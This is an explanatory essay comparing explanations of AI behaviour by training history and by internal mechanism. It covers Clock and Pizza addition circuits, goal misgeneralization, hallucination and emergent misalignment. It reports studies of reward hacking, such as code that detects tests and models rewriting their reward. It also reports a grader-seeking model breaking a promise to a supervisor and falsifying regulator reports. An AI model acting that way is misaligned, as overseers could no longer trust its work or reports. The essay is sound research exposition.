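Natural selection changes the make-up of a population without changing any individual's genes, whereas training changes the weights of a single network, which doesn't reproduce or compete with anything. The gradient also gives a direction in which to change each weight, while mutations arise whether or not they would help. In both processes, changes persist because of an effect they had, on reproduction in natural selection and on the loss in training.

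Researchers disagree about which of Tinbergen's four questions an account of training answers. In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Iyad Rahwan and colleagues applied the questions to machines and placed training under development, because training is how an individual machine acquires its behaviour. They used "evolution" for what happens across generations of machines, as when engineers copy a successful piece of software into later systems.

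Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, prefers to compare training itself to evolution. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, replacing evolution with stochastic gradient descent, the standard version of the update rule. She says that most of her colleagues try to find out how a model works, while she tries to find out why it works that way, which is almost the same division Mayr made in biology.

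*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that learning within a lifetime is the better comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a forecast that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable in many areas at once, while the methods for keeping them safe stop working. People who make this forecast often cite human history, in which abilities grew slowly for millions of years and then very fast.

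Pope replies that this happened for a reason specific to evolution. At a conservative two updates per second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Death then erases nearly everything the brain learned. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of it, knowledge could accumulate around 100,000 times faster than genetic change. Developers don't train AI models by running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and slightly adjusting the design of the next model, so Pope sees no similar store of lost learning that AI could start to keep.

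He also objects to treating ancestral life as humanity's training and modern life as its deployment. A person born today learns from modern surroundings from the start, so ancient and modern people are more like two networks with different training data. This seems right for whatever people learn. It is less convincing for responses that come largely from genes, which may include the jewel beetle's courtship of bottles. A beetle with such a response resembles a trained network given an unfamiliar input.

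Pope concludes that if we understand why human abilities grew rapidly, and the reason doesn't apply to AI, we shouldn't cite evolution in forecasts of AI progress at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* objects that this is too strict, because the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. In a footnote, Pope says that his own comparison, learning within a lifetime, may not be very informative either, though it is more informative than evolution.

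Pope's comparison is the best classification. An animal that learns from rewards is a single individual, as in development, and it keeps changes because of their effects, as in selection. But a newborn animal already has a brain that its genes helped to build, while a network usually starts from random weights. Developers sometimes also use real selection, training several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best on tests.

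None of these comparisons supplies a mechanism. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) mention Tinbergen's questions but rely mainly on Marr's levels, which they illustrate with a language model. At the computational level, the model completes sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, it might find the subject, work out whether it is singular or plural, and choose the verb to match. At the level of implementation, certain parts of the network encode the subject's number. "It was trained to predict the next word" gives us a reason to expect grammatical sentences, but the algorithm and its implementation depend on what is inside the model.

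### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers have looked inside small networks that all learned modular addition. This is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. With 113 numbers instead of 12, 100 + 50 is 37.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published an analysis of a small network that had learned this task from some of the possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised the training pairs, so it got those right and the others wrong. Only much later in training did it get the others right as well. A table of memorised answers and a general method for adding can have practically the same loss on the training pairs, and this network had used first one and then the other. (The researchers had penalised large weights, which made memorising relatively expensive.)

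The general method was trigonometry. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then uses the identity

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

and a similar one for the sine, to find the angle of the sum. Each possible answer c gets the score cos w(a + b − c), which is 1 when c is correct.

One value of k isn't enough to clearly separate the correct answer from every wrong one. If k is 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. If k is 40, an answer that is off by one scores −0.61, but one that is off by 17 scores 0.99. Adding the scores for both values gives 2 for the correct answer, 0.39 for the answer that is off by one and 1.58 for the answer that is off by 17. The network used several values of k at once.

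Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, also in 2023, found that some networks do the sum differently. They called Nanda's method the Clock and the other one the Pizza. In the Pizza method, the network adds the two points' coordinates, which amounts to finding the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1. Doubling that angle gives 2, which is the right answer. In symbols, the two points add up to

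2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second bracket gives the direction, and the factor in front gives the length. If the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, like 3 and 9 on a clock, the length is zero and there is no direction to double. A Pizza network therefore gives weaker scores when a and b are nearly opposite, and relies on other values of k for those pairs. In a Clock network, the strength of the scores doesn't depend on a − b, so researchers can tell which method a network uses. The method a network learned depended on details of its architecture, particularly how it combined information from the two inputs.

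Later work disputes whether these are really different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks all use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, you can identify a whole number from 0 to 14 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Similarly, each value of k narrows the answer to a rough group of candidates, and the network combines the groups.

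The two views may be less opposed than they sound. At a coarse level, both methods narrow down the answer several times and combine the results. At a finer level, one multiplies coordinates and the other adds them, so their scores differ. But McCracken and colleagues say earlier researchers were wrong to treat such variations as distinct algorithms. If they are right, someone who understands one of these networks can expect to find the same algorithm in the next, much as a biologist who knew the Antarctic antifreeze protein could have guessed the cod's. Whichever view is correct, nobody learned about the trigonometry from the fact that the networks were trained to add.

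### Hundreds of models, several rules

Clock and Pizza networks can both get every sum right, so the difference between them may not matter to a user. In other cases, models that agree on their training data give different answers on other inputs. Suppose a network learns to tell correct strings of brackets, such as (())(), from incorrect ones, such as ((). It could learn to check that the brackets pair up, with each opening bracket before its closing one, or to check only that there are equal numbers of the two. Both rules get every training example right if the data contain no string like )(, which has equal numbers but the wrong order.

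In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Victoria Li and colleagues, including Saphra, trained hundreds of small models independently on an artificial classification task of this sort. On new kinds of input, the models followed several different rules. The researchers also examined the models' attention patterns, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of its input. Models whose patterns were hierarchical on familiar inputs tended to apply a hierarchical rule to unfamiliar ones.

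Biderman and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the clusters of behaviour correspond to different internal mechanisms. But when Li and colleagues disabled the hierarchical patterns, some models still applied the hierarchical rule. The patterns therefore helped predict what a model would do, but were not necessarily part of how it did it. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that finding such a correlation across many runs supports a much stronger claim than inspecting one finished model. The training explanation was essentially the same for every model in the study, so it could not predict which rule a particular model would follow.

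### From "trained on reward" to "wants reward"

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward. It is an easy mistake to infer from this that a model trained this way wants reward, as Turner argued in 2022.

He imagined a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. A press does not by itself make the robot think about the button. If the robot later works out what the button does, it may have no reason to press it, because training strengthened its decisions about rubbish.

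Turner anticipated the reply that training selects models that get a lot of reward. He answered that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. Sober made the same point with his sieve and red marbles. Turner added that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people whose main aim is to reproduce.

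This refutes the inference, but it doesn't show that models won't want reward. If a robot learns a hundred unrelated tasks, they won't all involve a red object, but pleasing whoever gives the reward would work in every one. Turner acknowledged that varied training might therefore strengthen thoughts about reward, though he expected them to remain secondary.

Critics also questioned how many systems Turner's argument covers. It concerned algorithms like the simple update above, in which reward only adjusts the weights. Some other systems predict future rewards while running and choose actions by those predictions. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which ones. Other readers accepted Turner's main point but thought he had exaggerated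 how many researchers made the mistake.

Part of the dispute comes from using one word for two processes. *Two notions of a goal* separates the process that shapes an agent from the agent's own choice of actions. If training stops before people start using the agent, the agent still chooses actions but is no longer being shaped. "Reward is the target" can be true of the training but false of the agent. In an agent that keeps learning, as people do, both processes happen at once.

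### The coin that moved

What an agent learns to do can differ from what it was rewarded for. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that received a reward for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

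During training, getting the coin and running to the right-hand end had earned the same reward, as with the greenhouse network's two thermometers. Moving the coin made it possible to do one without the other. In further runs, the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, and agents became much better at collecting it.

"It was trained to get the coin" is true of the agent's history, but it is a poor guide to what the agent will do next. "It wants to reach the end of the level" predicts the agent's behaviour better, but it doesn't describe the mechanism either. The network might recognise the end wall, or it might just keep moving right and jump when something is in the way. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether more capable models want reward, because nothing suggests that a small game-playing network had any concept of reward.

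Language models learn about rewards, and about AI systems that pursue them, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had not appreciated this, and that reinforcement learning could strengthen existing reward-seeking thoughts. He still distinguished two behaviours that people call "reward hacking". One is finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers. The other is pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward value. He thought that nearly all known cases were of the first kind. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model chances to rewrite its own reward function, and it did so in fewer than 1 in 500 of about 33,000 trials.

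### Changing beliefs about the grader

A model that tries to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one that tries to please its grader (the automated process that scores its answers), as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026), describes a way to tell the two apart by altering what a model believes about the grader and measuring how much its behaviour changes.

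They gave the model further training on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. For one copy of the model, the documents said that the grader preferred one way of writing code and the company's leadership preferred another. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences. If R is how often a model writes code in style f, the measure is

R(grader prefers f, leadership opposes it) − R(leadership prefers f, grader opposes it).

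A positive result means the model sides with the grader. An earlier version of the method described only one party's preference and failed because models assumed the other parties would agree.

The researchers applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They used trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 kinds of coding task. On average, as training went on, the model sided more strongly with the grader over each of the user, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Its choices among those three changed much less. The increase was clear in some tasks and uncertain in others.

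They then tested a choice that mattered more. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership valued honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The change of documents therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

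Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four tests. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents may also have had unintended side effects, but to explain the results, these would have to grow as reinforcement learning progressed, and mainly where the grader was involved.

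The study doesn't show that o3 wants reward in Turner's sense. His test is whether a system reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish its task has not made that choice. Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition, which counts any model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. It also leaves open whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

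The researchers tested one part of a possible mechanism by altering a belief and observing the effect. They did not find where in the network the belief is or how it leads to action. They cite work in which Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model Claude Fable 5 and found representations connected with the grader. Suppressing these representations changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

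Højmark and colleagues also tested two openly available models before and after extra training in which they learned to cheat on coding tests. With that training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style in short Python tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. "It was trained on reward" is true of both cheating models and of the early and late versions of o3, but these models differ greatly in how much they act on what they believe the grader wants.

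## Three findings about models, explained by training and by mechanism

In 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of their team, Adam Kalai of OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

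Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a training explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The first part is about the phase in which a model learns to predict text. They argue that a model that predicted its training text well would produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in that text were true. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid them, but it would predict text badly, because people who write about someone's birthday usually give the date.

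Their proof uses the model as a judge of statements. Half of the statements are true ones from the source of the training text, and half are random false ones. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If M is the share of statements that the judge gets wrong, then

share of the model's own statements that are false ≥ 2M − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, or roughly how far its probabilities depart from how often things occur in the text. If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it cannot distinguish the right date from the other 364. The judge then does no better than chance, so M is about 0.5, while V/E is only 1/364. So if the model is well calibrated, nearly everything it states about such birthdays will be false.

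How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the moths in a trap are the only ones of their species there, the chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. Similarly, the share of birthdays that appear once indicates how many others are missing from the text.

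This result extends earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which used an odd definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in that framework is any statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 proof separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these errors to make models err more.

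### Why guessing pays

Developers train models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. The second part of the explanation is that hallucinations survive this training because of how developers test models. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Two models can each answer 600 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. A model that answers "I don't know" to the other 400 scores 600 and states nothing false, while one that guesses scores about 700 and makes about 300 false statements. Under these rules, guessing raises the expected score whenever it has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday.

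Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, and found that nine mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

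p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. When t is 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point. The guessing model's score falls to about 400, while the other model keeps its 600. When t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty as two, but their formula gives three.)

The arithmetic is right, but it describes what an ideal test-taker would do and doesn't show that real models learned to guess because of these tests. That explanation also depends on developers choosing training methods that raise benchmark scores, which they plausibly do. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. The model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before the training, but less closely afterwards. This fits their account, although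 other aspects of the training could have caused the change.

Vempala, a co-author, said in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that further training could in principle eliminate hallucinations. This is consistent with the mathematical bound, which applies only to calibrated models. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

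### Declining by default

None of this lets us predict which questions a particular model will answer falsely. Anthropic's researchers investigated this in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that represent something, and circuits, which are connected parts that carry out a computation. They trained a simpler stand-in for parts of the model and traced which of its features activated or suppressed which others. They then tested their findings by altering those features in the original model.

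When Anthropic's researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. A group of "can't answer" features was active. Features that are active whenever a user addresses the assistant switch these on, so the model leans towards refusal by default. Anthropic called this result counter-intuitive. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for the basketball player activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

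The researchers then activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed the same features while asking about Jordan, the model sometimes gave a word that suggested uncertainty. These results support the proposed circuit, but activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to activate features much more strongly than an ordinary question does, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

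The circuit also helps explain a hallucination that the researchers had not induced. They asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, who is less well known, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Several "known answer" features were weakly active in the Karpathy question, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. So the model seems to treat a familiar name as a sign that it has the answer. Like the jewel beetle's rule for finding females, this works most of the time, because models usually have more information about famous people.

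The two explanations are compatible. Kalai and colleagues describe a pressure to guess that comes from tests that reward guessing, and other training can counteract it. Developers also train models not to guess when they are speaking as the assistant, and in one model the combination produced a circuit that declines by default. Somebody who knew only how benchmarks score answers would have expected that model to invent a paper for Batson too.

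Claude may not be unusual in this. Ferrando and colleagues had already found features for known and unknown people and things in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Altering those features affected whether the model would answer. They tested this only in English.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the scoring is the cause, developers should change it on the benchmarks they care about most. Adding a separate test for hallucinations would do little, because a model would still score higher by guessing on all the other benchmarks. If familiar names are switching off the refusal, developers could check an answer whenever the "known answer" features are only weakly active. They could also train the model on questions it can't answer about famous people. This last remedy changes the training, but developers would not have thought of it from the scoring rules alone.

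### Training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour very broadly. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In their examples, an assistant responded to requests with code that contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

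Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. When Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but presented it as educational, most of the effect disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). So the flawed code can't be the whole cause. It also seems to matter that the assistant adds the flaws for a user who has not asked for them.

Later attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found more misalignment on all six benchmarks. The increase was 23.1 percentage points on deception, 19.5 on a test of truthfulness and 13.4 on their own test of alignment. But only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed a consistent effect, and both were very large (DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion).

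Results from other large models are more uniform. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models without extra fine-tuning, fine-tuned on insecure code, and fine-tuned on matching secure code. The researchers asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers. Alignment fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

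At the other extreme, Dickson found misaligned answers well under 1% of the time in a 2025 study of open models, though this was about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. Dickson's models also misbehaved somewhat more than usual after training on the educational version, so the framing seems to weaken the effect but doesn't always remove it.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. Its tests of eight open models on thirteen datasets measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. So even when a model was trained on insecure code, we can't tell from this whether it will misbehave elsewhere, or how.

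The phrase also doesn't explain why the change is so broad. A model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise unchanged could have the same loss on the training examples as one that misbehaved everywhere. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the broad change easier for the model to learn. This may resemble what happened in the greenhouse network, where training strengthened the route that was quickest to change and hardly changed the other. If a model can already represent a malicious character, making that character more active may be the quickest way to produce insecure code.

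### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They then tested which features could make the original model misbehave. The most effective was feature 10, which they named "toxic persona".

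They had several reasons for the name. The training documents that activated the feature most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters. The feature also responded to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules), most strongly to those meant to change the assistant's identity. Artificially activating the feature pushed the original model towards misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced them. Since the feature affects the original model too, fine-tuning did not have to create the character from nothing.

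*Re-Emergent Misalignment* defends a rival account, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more (a correlation of −0.60). This would fit the rival account if they had more safety training to lose, though they may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. But Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Those models had much less safety training to erode, so erosion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

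If bad examples cause the misbehaviour, the obvious remedy is to remove them or mix in good ones. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in benign data, partly because they think training only on narrow data poorly represents how developers train models in practice. A developer who discovers the problem later might instead add a round of training on good behaviour.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested such a round by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the conversation began with instructions resembling those in the coding data, it again misbehaved substantially on two of the eight questions. The result was similar for DeepSeek-V3.1. A developer who ran only the standard test would have thought the extra training had worked.

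Knowing the mechanism, developers could try suppressing the toxic persona feature, or monitoring it as a warning sign even when the answers look harmless. It is worth testing whether the feature would give a warning in this case. Fine-tuning can produce many kinds of misbehaviour, so it would be surprising if one feature caused them all.

### A mechanism that wasn't

Researchers have sometimes mistaken part of a trained network for a mechanism. Networks that classify images can contain neurons (single units of the network) that respond to only one class. A neuron that responds only to dogs looks like the part that recognises dogs. In the mid-2010s, such class-selective neurons seemed a promising way to understand what networks were doing.

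Biderman and colleagues describe two studies of selective neurons, such as those that respond to dogs. In 2021, Leavitt and Morcos found that these neurons damage a network's performance. In 2023, Ranadive and colleagues explained why the neurons exist by tracing them to an early stage of training. The neurons were vestigial, like the small bones that remain of a horse's side toes. A neuron's response to dogs is therefore not enough to show that it helps the finished network recognise dogs.

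Naomi Saphra, who prefers to compare training to evolution, thinks researchers often make this kind of mistake. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay from 2023, she uses that name for methods that examine only the final state of a model and ignore how it developed. For centuries, she writes, Europeans thought that a cuckoo's egg honoured the bird whose nest it was in, by giving her a chance to show Christian hospitality. Without considering how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved, it would have been hard to see that the host was being cheated. (Counting how many of the host's own chicks survived would also have raised doubts.)

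Her example from language models is harder to settle by looking at the end result. Some models represent words more similarly if they are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure. The model may have learned the structure, or it may have learned only which words go together, since words like "football" and "match" are often neighbours. Saphra finds the first explanation more convincing for some models because they learn short phrases first, and then learn longer-distance relationships more easily when they can build them out of those phrases.

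Saphra nearly made the mistake herself. Her colleagues had fine-tuned text classifiers many times from different random starting points, and the resulting models fell into clusters that behaved differently on new kinds of text. The team suspected that some models were trapped in the worse cluster, but those models might only have been slower to reach the better one. The team examined versions saved during training and found that some models did move to the better cluster, while those at the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it. Saphra recommends this check to anyone who studies a finished model.

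### Where did the mechanism come from?

Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, go further and argue that most research on mechanisms inside neural networks neglects the "ultimate cause" of the structures it finds, meaning the history of how training produced them. They would rather ask why a model developed a behaviour than why it gave a certain output, because an account of training can apply to every model the training produces.

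Their best example is the induction head, a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, just as models become better at learning from examples in a prompt. Later studies found, for instance, that a model relies less on induction heads for a task as it memorises that task in its weights. Researchers who looked only at the finished model might have missed the role induction heads played earlier.

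Watching training alone can't show that one change caused another, so in the best studies researchers also intervene. Chen and colleagues noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of grammatical structure and that their grammar improves soon afterwards. They then changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it caused the improvement.

Biderman and colleagues also criticise correcting models after training without finding out what went wrong. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model was still biased. The extra training in *Conditional misalignment* was the same kind of repair.

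One of their warnings also applies to the toxic persona. Sparse autoencoders can produce plausible-looking features even from an untrained network with random weights, so a feature's apparent meaning is weak evidence that the model uses it. The interventions by Wang and colleagues are much better evidence because they changed the model's behaviour.

### The case for studying the finished model

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it will do, and its weights determine that regardless of how they came about. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Saphra and Biderman, argue for studying a model's internal workings. They write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They also worry that behavioural tests will miss a model that is only pretending to share its developers' aims, though they are less sure that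 current methods can find such a model. Their survey covers training as well as finished models.

The selective neurons are weaker evidence for Biderman and colleagues' position than they first appear. Leavitt and Morcos found that the neurons did harm two years before anyone traced their origin, so researchers did not need the history to show that the obvious interpretation was wrong. The history explained why a network would contain neurons that make it worse. Similarly, Anthropic's researchers could test the "can't answer" circuit by altering a finished model, without knowing when in training the circuit had formed. Saphra accepts that some claims about a model need no evidence from training, and that causal claims need interventions.

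Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are more sceptical of internal evidence. They consider the methods for finding beliefs, desires and intentions inside a model "too fragile" for the task. For example, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe, a small separate network, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence was true. They trained it on affirmative sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it failed on negative ones, so it had not been detecting truth in general.

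Friedman and Duede acknowledge that later probes overcame many of these problems. But even a reliable probe for truth might not detect belief. A careful driver may act as though every other driver were drunk without believing it. To find out whether someone believes something or is only acting on it for now, we change the stakes and see whether they still treat it as true. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can make such fine distinctions and think researchers should start from how models behave in many different situations.

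They borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects in the dark by producing an electric field. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that affect a small area. When they tried small signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

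The same approach can work on language models without examining their internals. Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as which kind of utensils to use. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Sui and colleagues found that hallucinated answers are measurably more story-like than accurate ones. This suggests that checking story-like answers more carefully could be another remedy for hallucinations.

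Friedman and Duede's criticism does not count against the finding that one feature in Claude suppresses another, since that finding is not about beliefs. But it is a good reason to be careful with the label "known answer", which makes the features sound like knowledge. By asking about different people, including Karpathy, the researchers found that these features can be active when the model doesn't know the answer.

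Testing behaviour also has a weakness, because somebody has to choose which situations to test. The model in *Conditional misalignment* passed the standard test but failed when the conversation began with coding instructions. A conversation can begin in endless ways, and the researchers had reason to try that one because they knew the model had been trained on insecure code.
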